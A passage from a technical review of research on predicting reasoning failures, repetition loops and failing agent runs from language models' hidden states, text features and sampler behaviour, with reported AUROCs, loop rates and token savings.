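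Bulut fixed the design of a second test before seeing the results. It used 4-bit versions of two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The baseline used the model's identity, the problem's topic and official difficulty level, and simple statistics of the problem's text. The full version added 15 measures from the first 512 tokens, including entropy, step size, change of direction and a spectrum. Over 33 attempts at 17 held-out problems, AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853. The interval for the gain runs from −0.054 to +0.167, so the test found no reliable improvement but could easily have missed a moderate one. The extra measures lowered AUROC by 0.090 (interval −0.213 to +0.033) for a second outcome, whether the model could usually solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens.

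The within-problem result is the stronger evidence because it is based on 5,632 solutions and has narrow intervals. However, it covers only one 7B model, one subject and the first 512 tokens.

Bulut later tested whether a probe trained for same-problem comparisons would do better, subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training to remove most of the information about difficulty. This probe was at chance after 4 tokens, reached 0.556 after 32 (interval 0.522 to 0.588), and scored between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Separate probes for each problem found a strong signal in only three of the 22 problems, and those three accounted for 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of the three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning, which would be clear from the text alone.

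### Studies that compared attempts at the same problem

None of the main results above for StALT, late steps, EigenTrack or probe curves compares different attempts at the same problem. Sun and colleagues generated one solution per question, so they could not make this comparison. Furuya and Tanimura ran every model five times, so their traces could support it.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) does make the comparison and finds a signal. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. It answered synthetic logic questions, such as whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules. The probe used hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens.

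Across questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. On a second set of 1,164 questions, confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted errors about as well as the hidden states, so question difficulty could explain much of the first result. But when Kirin paired a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked 74% of the 73 pairs correctly, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points either way.

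The contrast with Bulut's null result may come from the task. The logic answers were at most 448 tokens long, so 48 tokens could contain a substantial part of the argument, but only a tiny part of a long mathematical trace. The probe also averaged over tokens instead of using the newest ones. A language model fine-tuned to judge the same text did about as well as the probe, which means that much of the information was available in the text itself. Kirin could not establish the effect on GSM8K or on a related version of the model.

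Bulut mentions one other same-problem comparison, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which used probes on complete traces. Right and wrong attempts at the same problem differed by as little as 0.13 standard deviations, which would be an AUROC of 0.54 if both followed normal distributions of equal width. Chen and colleagues also compared answers to the same problem, by taking a vote among the more promising half, and the gain was small.

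### Whether late divergence survives

No one has yet tested whether right and wrong solutions to the same problem also separate late, so the late separation could reflect differences in difficulty between problems. The low early score of 0.63 in the Microsoft study does not rule this out, even though a hard problem is hard from the start. In Bulut's data, the newest hidden state soon lost most of its information about difficulty, although difficulty still predicted failure almost perfectly. Information about difficulty could therefore be weak early on and become detectable again as the working accumulates, raising the late score.

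Late in a trace, the model may have already stated its answer. When Kirin checked 1,557 logic answers, 56% had stated the correct conclusion before the line reserved for the final answer. A probe at that line may therefore be checking a finished answer, which is useful for deciding whether to show it to a user, rather than forecasting one. On 680 questions, hidden states from the text before that line had an AUROC 0.11 higher than length and token confidence. This improvement held on those questions after Kirin added proof depth and prompt length to the comparison, but on 599 new questions it was only 0.03 and could have been zero.

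The most detailed evidence about complete traces comes from *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3-4B and 8B on hard mathematics problems. A probe on the hidden states of all the steps reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

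They then restarted each failed trace from many intermediate points to see whether the model could reach the right answer. More than half of the failures were on problems that the model almost never solved, even when it started from the beginning. In other traces, the model could have succeeded until one step ruined its chances. The rest were near misses, in which the model could have recovered at every point they tested.

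The 8B probe rated as probably correct about 80% of the failures on problems the model could not solve, 81% of the traces ruined by one step, and 47% of the near misses. If it had tracked only difficulty, it should have given the problems the model could not solve its lowest scores. These results suggest that the probe responds to something in the attempt itself, perhaps visible hesitation, and misses most of the confident failures. However, the ordering depended on how Subhnil and colleagues trained the probe. A second probe on the same hidden states gave lower scores to traces ruined by one step than to near misses.

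No single probe located the step that ruined the reasoning better than a rule that used only the length of the trace and always guessed a late step. For the 4B model, a probe trained specifically to find that step did worse than the rule in all ten runs. An operator could not rely on these probes to find the last sound step and have the model retry from there.

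## Repetition and loops

A reasoning trace can fail to reach an answer because the model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. The token trajectory then repeatedly returns to nearly the same points, so the terms "loop" and "attractor" describe repetition better than hallucination. Hidden states separate looping text from ordinary text almost perfectly, but simple text checks can also recognise a loop once it has started, and predicting one beforehand is much harder.

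### How repetition reinforces itself

Much of the later work builds on experiments that Xu, Liu and colleagues reported in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022). They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles, gave it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of every token in each copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first, and the probability kept rising almost steadily until it levelled off. This self-reinforcement occurred even with strings of random words, but it was stronger for sentences to which the model assigned a high probability from the start, the kind a model writes when it always picks the most probable token.

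Current models behave the same way. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) made the same measurement with up to 200 copies on eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. By the end, the typical chance of the next token breaking the loop was one in 400 in Llama-3.2-3B, where the effect was weakest, and about one in 66 million in Gemma-2-9B, where it was strongest.

Attention helps keep a loop going. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B attend mainly to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones. Once copies of a passage fill the recent text, the model attends mostly to those copies, which makes another copy more likely.

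### Several mechanisms behind the same text

Identical loops can arise in different ways. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences. When the models generated the most likely token at each step, 82% of the continuations became repetitive. They then put two copies of each repeated passage in a new prompt, which made the model produce the same loop by copying.

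Although the output was identical, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's confidence differed between the two kinds of loop. In natural loops, it gave the repeated tokens high probability from the beginning. In copied loops, it started out uncertain and became confident over the next few cycles. A monitor that looks for unusually high confidence could therefore detect natural loops earlier than copied ones. Part of the difference in confidence may come from the set-up, since the copied passage appears without the text that originally preceded it. The two kinds of loop also relied on partly different attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer.

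Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for the mechanism in the feed-forward parts of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. A neuron here is a single number that the feed-forward part computes on the way to its update. For each neuron $n$ they compared its average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after:

$$\Delta_n = \bar a_n^{\text{after}} - \bar a_n^{\text{before}}$$

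A few neurons had a very large $\Delta_n$, and in Gemma-2B the activation of the top ones kept rising as the repetition continued. These repetition neurons were most common in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle layers.

Hiraoka and Inui set the activations of repetition neurons to zero from the start of a loop. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, while switching off random neurons had less effect. Repetition neurons therefore contribute to loops, but most loops continue without them. Hiraoka and Inui also caused repetition by raising these neurons' activations in normal text. Raising the activations of random neurons produced many repetitive texts too, so a general disturbance of the hidden state can be enough to start a loop.

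### Why reasoning models loop

Repetition had become less of a problem as models and training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues measured it on problems from AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if a 30-token passage appeared at least 20 times. The table shows the rates at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token.

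| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the model that OpenThinker3 imitates | 4% |

Looping was more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest third of the problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest third. The Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeatedly wrote that they were about to present it.

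Pipis and colleagues attribute looping mainly to imperfect learning. Suppose a large model takes the next step of a proof with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. A small model trained to imitate it can easily learn to restate facts, but may be unable to tell which of five possible steps is the right one. It spreads the 0.7 evenly over the five, giving each 0.14. At temperature 0 it restates the fact, because 0.3 is now the highest single probability, and it makes the same choice when it reaches the same point again.

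They reproduced this with a small transformer trained to find routes through a graph. When the right turn was hard to learn, the model kept going back to the start and solved only 5% of the graphs at temperature 0, while random guessing would have solved 20%. In another version, all five turns were equally good, but the model tended to choose the same one each time it returned, and it solved 44%. A little randomness raised that to about 99%. In the version with the hard turn, randomness reduced the looping but did not make the model better at identifying the right turn, and its routes at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as necessary.

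A trace from OpenThinker3-1.5B fits the same explanation. Pipis and colleagues cut it off just before the final loop and had OpenThinker3-1.5B and QwQ-32B continue from there. At temperature 0, the smaller model looped in all five continuations and QwQ-32B in none. At temperature 0.7, a language model classified 34 of QwQ-32B's 50 continuations as containing an insight needed for the solution, compared with one of the smaller model's 50.

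Compressing a model can also make it loop more, a problem that standard accuracy tests can miss. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) pruned a Llama model, removing some of its parts, and then retrained it briefly. At temperature 0, the share of repetitive texts rose from 27% to 63%.

Lee and colleagues separate the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. If $R$ is the probability of entering, $\rho$ the highest probability of staying for one more token, and $\ell$ the number of tokens in a row that make a text count as repetitive, then

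$$P(\text{repetitive text}) \le R\,\rho^{\ell}$$

With $\ell = 100$, lowering $\rho$ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the factor $\rho^\ell$ from 0.37 to 0.006. Loops are also easy to avoid as they begin. When Lee and colleagues replaced just the first two tokens of each loop in the unpruned model's output with other likely tokens, the share of repetitive texts fell from 27% to 11% at temperature 0, and from 5.9% to 0.7% with random sampling.

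### LoopBench and the rates in stronger models

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench to provoke loops. It has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, route planning in a grid, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. A *numerical loop* repeats digits for more than 500 tokens in total, and a *statement loop* repeats one or more sentences.

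The open models in the table ran at temperature 0.6 with a mild penalty on repeated tokens. DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini and Claude ran with default settings and reasoning switched on.

| Model | Statement loops, LoopBench | Numerical loops, LoopBench | All loops, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% | 17.1% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% | 14.0% | 6.7% |
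| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 8.7% | 13.7% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.3% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.3% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5% of problems designed to cause loops, and on none of the competition problems. Both models date from 2025, so the best current models may loop less often. Among open models, Chen and Wang found loops in 4.5% of outputs from the more recent Qwen3.6-35B, compared with 15.6% from Qwen3-4B on the same prompts.

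Duan and colleagues conclude that looping has no clear relation to model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But the figures from Duan and colleagues suggest that the relation depends on the kind of loop. Statement loops became rarer as model size increased in both the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and the Qwen3 models, while numerical loops showed no consistent trend.

Some of LoopBench's problems also encourage loops for reasons that have little to do with a model's ability. One asks for a route from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9) that changes one coordinate by 1 at each move and avoids every intermediate point whose coordinates sum to a multiple of 3. No such route exists, because the sum changes by 1 at each move and has to pass through 3. Another asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros,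 which would count as a numerical loop in a model that uses one token per digit.

### What happens to the hidden states

When a loop begins, the entropy of the next-token prediction falls towards zero. Duan and colleagues also compared the hidden states of the same token in successive cycles, such as the word "But" at the start of a repeated paragraph. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the cosine similarity between one cycle and the next rose quickly across the layers and came close to 1 after many cycles, while the distance between the states fell almost to zero. They call this a state collapse. Much of this is expected, because the model is processing the same token after the same recent text.

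More usefully, they found that meaning can start repeating before the words do. They averaged the last-layer hidden states over each sentence of a trace and grouped sentences with similar averages into 200 clusters. In the traces they plotted, the sequence of clusters became periodic well before any sentence repeated word for word. In one Qwen trace, the model had stopped making progress but was still varying its phrasing, and a single cluster contained both "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I need to think about the equation differently".

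These plots show individual traces, so they do not establish how often meaning repeats before wording does. Duan and colleagues also compared the text of 50 looping and 50 normal samples and found that words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually frequent just before a loop.

### Recognising a loop and predicting one

A linear probe trained to distinguish looping hidden states from normal ones reached AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B for loops already under way. To predict statement loops, Duan and colleagues ran the probe on every sentence and looked for a sustained rise in its score before the first verbatim repeat.

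They used CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard method for detecting a change in a series of measurements. If $x_i$ is the probe's score for sentence $i$ and $r$ is the average score in normal traces, the running sum is

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Scores above $r$ raise the sum and scores below $r$ lower it, though the sum never falls below zero. The alarm goes off when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. For example, if $r$ is −0.5, the threshold is 2, and the required run is two sentences, then scores above −0.5 raise the sum, and the alarm goes off once the sum has been above 2 for two consecutive sentences.

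| Sentence | Probe score | Score minus $r$ | Running sum | Above 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0 | No |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | No |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.0 | Yes, alarm |

Duan and colleagues tested the alarm on eight open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using at least 50 looping and 50 normal traces for each. The alarm went off only after three to five consecutive sentences above the threshold, depending on the model. It went off before 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead, and in 24% to 34% of normal traces. When a single sentence above the threshold was enough, it caught 72% to 86% of loops but also went off in 40% to 62% of normal traces.

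Predicting a loop is therefore much less reliable than recognising one. For Phi-4-reasoning, the alarm flagged 74% of the traces that looped and 28% of those that didn't. If that were its only setting, its AUROC would be 0.73. Half of the test traces contained loops, a proportion that is rare in practice. If 5% of 1,000 runs looped, the alarm would, at the same rates, flag 37 of the 50 looping runs and 266 of the 950 healthy ones, so only about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

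The 5% rate is high for a strong model. On LoopBench, nearly all the loops in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were numerical. The alarm covers only statement loops, which occurred in 0.3% of these models' answers. At that rate, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had statement loops in 45% of its answers, so about 72% of alarms would be correct for that model.

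Task difficulty could account for part of even this performance, since the models answered at temperature 0, which gives only one answer per problem.

### Word Salad Chopper

*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar probe to stop loops soon after they begin. The paper tests three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs: Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. When these models answered graduate-level science questions at temperature 0, 57% to 63% of their tokens were in paragraphs that nearly duplicated an earlier one.

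The probe takes the last-layer hidden state at each paragraph break as input. After it flags two paragraphs in a row, the system cuts the text off and prompts the model to finish its answer within a fixed number of tokens. For Qwen-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.99 at temperature 0. At temperature 0.6, it was 0.95 to 0.97 on three datasets and 0.80 on AIME 2025.

At temperature 0, the method shortened responses by 25% to 57% and changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. At temperature 0.6, where the models looped less and escaped loops more often, it shortened responses by at most 27%, and by almost nothing for Llama-8B on easy problems. In Qwen-7B's AIME traces at this temperature, only 14% of the paragraphs after the cut-off point were near-duplicates, compared with 82% at temperature 0. The follow-up prompt is therefore needed to preserve accuracy. Cutting Qwen-7B off without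 it lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 91% to 83%, and adding the prompt brought it back to 90%.

Xie and colleagues considered simpler alternatives. They argue that fixed rules miss repetitions whose wording changes slightly, and that comparing every paragraph with all earlier ones takes too long during generation. One common kind of penalty on tokens the model has already used lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 91% to 44%.

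Their case against comparing paragraphs is weaker than it looks. They produced the probe's training labels by comparing each paragraph with up to 100 preceding ones, using a small sentence encoder and a similarity threshold of 0.99. Each new paragraph therefore needs one pass through the encoder and at most 100 comparisons, which is probably little computation compared with generating the paragraph. The probe has learned to approximate this text check, and they did not compare how many tokens each method would save.

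### Text checks and locked loops

A text check has to be strict to avoid false alarms. Pipis and colleagues' rule requires 20 appearances of a 30-token passage. When they relaxed it to 10 appearances of a 10-token passage, the share of QwQ-32B's responses that counted as looping rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all of the additional responses they inspected across models were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. But a stricter rule detects loops later. A loop with a 50-token cycle has to run for 980 tokens before the original rule detects it, about 3% of the 30,000 tokens the models were allowed.

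Chen and Wang address loops at the sampler, the part of the system that picks each token from the model's probabilities. They explain why some loops never end. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach a limit such as 0.9. With that limit, if the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only candidate. If this is true of every token in the repeated passage, the sampler cannot leave the loop.

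Let $Q_j$ be the probability of completing copy $j$ of the passage. The probability that the loop survives $m$ more copies after the first $k$ is

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}) = \prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} Q_j$$

If each token in a ten-token passage has a probability of 0.95, plain sampling has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of completing one more copy and an 8% chance of completing five. With top-p sampling at 0.9, both chances are 100%. In tests on the eleven models, top-p sampling at 0.9 left 71% to 100% of the passages locked after many repetitions, while plain sampling left none. Removing the top-p limit does not prevent every loop, because a model with a very small chance of escape may not escape within a few thousand tokens. With plain sampling at temperature 0.6, Qwen3-4B still looped until it ran out of tokens in 53 of 360 structured outputs, such as tables and JSON files, compared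 with 59 at its default settings.

A fixed penalty does not guarantee an escape either. Subtracting 2 from the logit of every token already used only raises the probability at which a token is certain to lock from 0.9 to 0.985. To guarantee an escape, the penalty has to keep growing. DRY, a popular sampler for locally run models, has a penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage. To protect formatting, however, it restarts the count at every line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk, so loops in structured text can survive it.

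Chen and Wang instead count how many times the last 24 tokens have already appeared with the same next token. From the second time on, they subtract a penalty from that token's logit, starting at 0.8 and tripling each time. Across 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 319 looped until they reached the token limit at the default settings, compared with 150 with DRY and one with Chen and Wang's penalty alone. On two sets of mathematics problems, their penalty left accuracy at its default level for both models tested, while DRY lowered it by 2.5 to 14.2 points.

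The count interferes when a user asks for repetition. Given 160 such requests each, two models succeeded on 126 and 120 by default, but only 76 and 62 with the count.

### When internal access is worth having

A text check or a change to the sampler can handle most verbatim loops without hidden states. Hidden states could help when a model keeps rewording the same idea, which a search for exact copies misses, or when an operator wants to act before the loop begins.

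Acting on an early alarm saves tokens overall only if each false alarm wastes very few. In the example with 1,000 runs, the alarm for Phi-4-reasoning goes off about 1,420 tokens before a loop begins. A strict text check stops a loop with a 50-token cycle 980 tokens after it begins, so the early alarm saves about 2,400 tokens for each of the 37 loops it catches, or about 88,800 in total. The 266 false alarms would cancel that saving if each wasted about 330 tokens. Restarting a healthy run would usually waste more than that, while a short prompt to reconsider might waste less.

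Duan and colleagues tested such an intervention by inserting an instruction to conclude and give the answer. When they inserted it after a sentence had appeared three times, which a text check can detect, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 80% of cases. Inserting it at the early alarm instead raised this rate to 88%, and raised the corresponding Llama-8B model's rate from 70% to 74%. They did not report whether the answers were correct, or how the instruction affected healthy runs flagged by mistake.

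## Predicting that an agent run will fail

An operator loses little by stopping a model that is stuck in a loop. It is harder to decide when to stop an agent that may be heading for failure, because its work often looks normal until the end and some runs that start badly recover. Two studies from 2026 differ on how much hidden states help. One used them to stop failing runs within a few rounds and saved up to 60% of all tokens. The other found that early hidden states barely distinguished failing runs from successful runs of the same task.

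### What changes when a model works in rounds

An agent's actions and the results its tools return become part of the text that the model processes in the next round, so the model's hidden states depend on outside events as well as on its own output. The run's outcome is known only at the end. Stopping after an earlier round saves the resources that the remaining rounds would use, but it risks ending a run that would have succeeded.

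The late outcome also makes it hard to label the training data. The simplest method gives every round the final label of its run, although a failed run may begin with the same sensible actions as a successful one. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared these outcome labels with labels that change to "failing" only at the first serious error that the agent never corrects. A language model located that error in each finished run. At an alarm threshold of 0.5, monitors trained on outcome labels stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, while monitors trained on the error-based labels stopped about 28%. Part of the gap arises because outcome labels mark more rounds as failing, which raises all the scores. An operator could correct for that by choosing a higher threshold.

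### The abort cascade

Ruan and colleagues labeled each run by its final outcome but set their thresholds on successful runs. In TextCraft, the crafting game, their three small agents had up to 20 rounds to make an item by following recipes. In WebShop, they had up to 10 rounds to find and buy a product that matched a request.

After each of the first six rounds, a logistic regression estimates the risk of failure from the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action, at one fixed layer. If the estimate exceeds that round's threshold, the system aborts the run. Ruan and colleagues call each check a gate and the series a cascade. A run that would succeed has to pass every gate, so false alarms accumulate over the rounds. The main target was for 90% of such runs to pass all six gates.

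To set the threshold for one gate, they take the successful calibration runs that are still going in that round and count how many would survive a candidate threshold. They use this count to compute a lower bound on the true survival rate at 95% confidence (the Clopper-Pearson bound), then choose the strictest threshold for which the bound still meets the gate's own target. This requires many successful runs. If all 60 successful runs survive, the bound is $0.05^{1/60}$, or 95.1%, so a gate with a 95% target and 60 examples must let all of them continue.

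The losses can be split unequally among the gates. Ruan and colleagues tried six targets for each gate and tested all 46,656 combinations on a separate set of tasks. They kept the combination that saved the most tokens while at least 92% of successful runs survived, two points above the overall target. The table compares the result with the best single gate.

| Tokens saved | Single gate, 90% survive | Cascade, 90% survive | Cascade, 95% survive |
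|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

These are averages over 20 random divisions of the tasks. The cascade's savings at the 90% target had a standard deviation of 6 to 12 points. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, savings at the 95% target fell to 10.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, which had few successful runs to set thresholds from. Ruan and colleagues calculated all the savings by replaying finished runs and counting the tokens after the abort. They did not include the overhead of extracting hidden states from a live system or spend the saved tokens on new attempts.

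A cascade that used only the agent's visible behaviour saved much less than one that used the hidden-state probe. At the 95% target, it saved 9.9% compared with 41.6% for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, and 24.8% compared with 42.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft. Adding the behavioural features to the probe did not help. The behavioural cascade had only five features: two averages of the agent's token probabilities, the length of the latest action, the length of the text so far, and a count of error messages. None of these describes the task, while the hidden state depends on the whole prompt, so the probe may have done better because it had information about the task rather than about how the run was going.

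Richer records of behaviour can also predict failure about as well as some internal signals. Pan and colleagues computed 31 counts and rates from the logs of web agents, covering loops, repeated clicks and failed actions. They also asked the agent ten times at each step what it would do next, and measured how much the answers differed. Their agents ran on Qwen3-VL-30B, Kimi 2.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the threshold set to stop at most 20% of successful runs, the best version of their monitor caught about 44% of failures on each of two benchmarks, compared with 42% and 40% for a monitor based on token probabilities. This comparison excluded Claude, which does not expose token probabilities. Pan and colleagues did not test hidden states.

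### Comparing runs of the same task

To separate the state of a run from the difficulty of its task, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used collections of runs in which a model attempts the same task several times. They found that more than 99.93% of the pairs of runs compared in a pooled AUROC came from different combinations of task and model. As with reasoning traces, this score can be high even if a monitor cannot rank two attempts at the same task. In a collection of runs by 17 models, the benchmark's difficulty rating and subject label had a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Predictors based on the start of the run had a pooled AUROC of only 0.73 to 0.75, and an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54 among attempts at the same task.

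One study tested whether hidden states predict failure on 500 software tasks, with ten attempts at each by Laguna-XS.2 and by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers fed the logged tokens back through the models and trained linear probes on the hidden states of the last token written after 1, 3, 5 and 10 rounds, at four layers. Within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. The best Qwen probe reached 0.551.

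A much simpler predictor also outperformed the probes on mixed tasks. For Laguna, a regression on three measures of length (the token position, its logarithm and the number of rounds) had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe, but its within-task AUROC was about 0.50, or chance. The hidden states contained a great deal of information about the task, enough for probes to predict the length almost perfectly and identify which software project the task came from.

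The same procedure found a planted signal perfectly, so an inadequate probe does not explain the weak result. But the test could have missed a small effect. For Laguna, it rules out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not one of 0.53. The Laguna result also covers only runs of up to 16,000 tokens, because memory limits forced Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues to leave out longer ones.

### What early stopping is worth

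To test whether such signals are useful in practice, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed the recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many tasks each policy solved. One policy used no information from the run in progress and chose the next task by its expected chance of success per token. With 2 million tokens, it solved 162 of the 500 tasks for Qwen3.6. Taking the tasks in turn solved 53, and a policy given every task's true success rate solved 173.

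The difficulty estimates started from the other model's results on the same tasks, and the two models' success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The policy also used each task's average cost, computed from all the recorded runs. An operator deploying an agent on entirely new tasks would have neither the earlier results nor the average costs.

Adding a monitor that aborted runs after five rounds did not increase the number of tasks solved. The average fell by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks across budgets, though none of these changes was clearly different from zero. Aborting runs without choosing between tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing between them, and did no better than taking the tasks in turn. The monitor used the agent's sequence of actions, not its hidden states.

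Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then simulated better monitors to find how accurate one must be for stopping runs to help. With Laguna, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 at a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 at 5 million. If its errors fell mostly on hard tasks, it needed 0.90 to 1.00. In a larger set of coding runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor gave no benefit at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, presumably because a policy that already avoids hopeless tasks leaves few failing runs to stop. The early monitors they tested had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55.

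### Hopeless tasks and bad runs

The two studies can both be right, because a monitor can save tokens by stopping work on very hard tasks without being able to tell which runs of a feasible task will fail. In the earlier example of ten attempts each at an easy and a hard task, nine attempts succeed on the easy task and one on the hard task. A monitor that identifies the hard task and stops all ten runs of it after the first round keeps nine of the ten successful runs, which meets the 90% target exactly. If all full runs use the same number of tokens and the first round uses a tenth of them, the monitor saves 45% of the tokens. Yet its within-task AUROC is 0.5, as it is for any score that depends only on the task.

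The one successful run it stops is the only run that solved the hard task. A survival rate averaged over all successful runs does not show that the agent can no longer solve that task.

Such a monitor can still help an operator who wants to cut costs and is willing to give up on the hard tasks, although a prediction made before the run would also save the cost of the first round. It can't help replace a bad attempt with a better one, because it would give the new attempt the same score and stop it too.

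The published results do not show whether Ruan and colleagues built a monitor that detects a run going wrong or one that detects hard tasks. Their AUROCs pool runs from 100 TextCraft tasks with eight runs each, or 200 WebShop tasks with four runs each, so at most about 1% of the pairs of failed and successful runs in TextCraft, and 0.5% in WebShop, can come from the same task. They tested each probe only on tasks outside its training set, which prevents it from relying on memorised tasks but not from using signs that a new task is hard. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, AUROC was already 0.86 after one round, when the agent had taken a single action, so task difficulty is a plausible explanation there.

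The signal for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop looks more like it comes from the run. AUROC rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. The request stayed the same, so the additional information must have come from what happened during the run. That information could still be about the task, for example if the search results showed that few products matched the request.

Ruan and colleagues could answer the question with the runs they already have. If every task had equal numbers of successes and failures, TextCraft would provide 1,600 same-task pairs and WebShop 800. The real numbers are lower, but may be enough to report within-task AUROC at each gate. They could also run the same cascade on a score that depends only on the task, such as a probe on the prompt before the first action. If this version saved nearly as many tokens, monitoring the run would add little. They would also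 need to report how many successful runs on hard tasks the cascade allows to finish, and how many tasks the agent solves when the saved tokens are used for new attempts.

### Later signals and stronger models

A monitor has more information to use as a run progresses. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed 63,657 coding runs of at least ten rounds each by three Llama-3 models. The within-task AUROC of predictions from behavioural features rose from 0.509 after one round to 0.598 after ten. They also cite FailFast–RestartSmart, a monitor that cut token use by 15% to 20% by restarting unpromising runs of coding tasks. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps.

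The improvement does not occur with every model. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 through 20 rounds. Across the 17 models in another collection, capability correlated at −0.66 with within-task AUROC, so failures were harder to predict in stronger models. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These figures also come from behavioural features, and each is uncertain because the collection contains only 1,000 same-task pairs, about 59 per model.

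Ruan and colleagues tested the abort cascade only on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Models this small may fail in ways that are unusually easy to detect.

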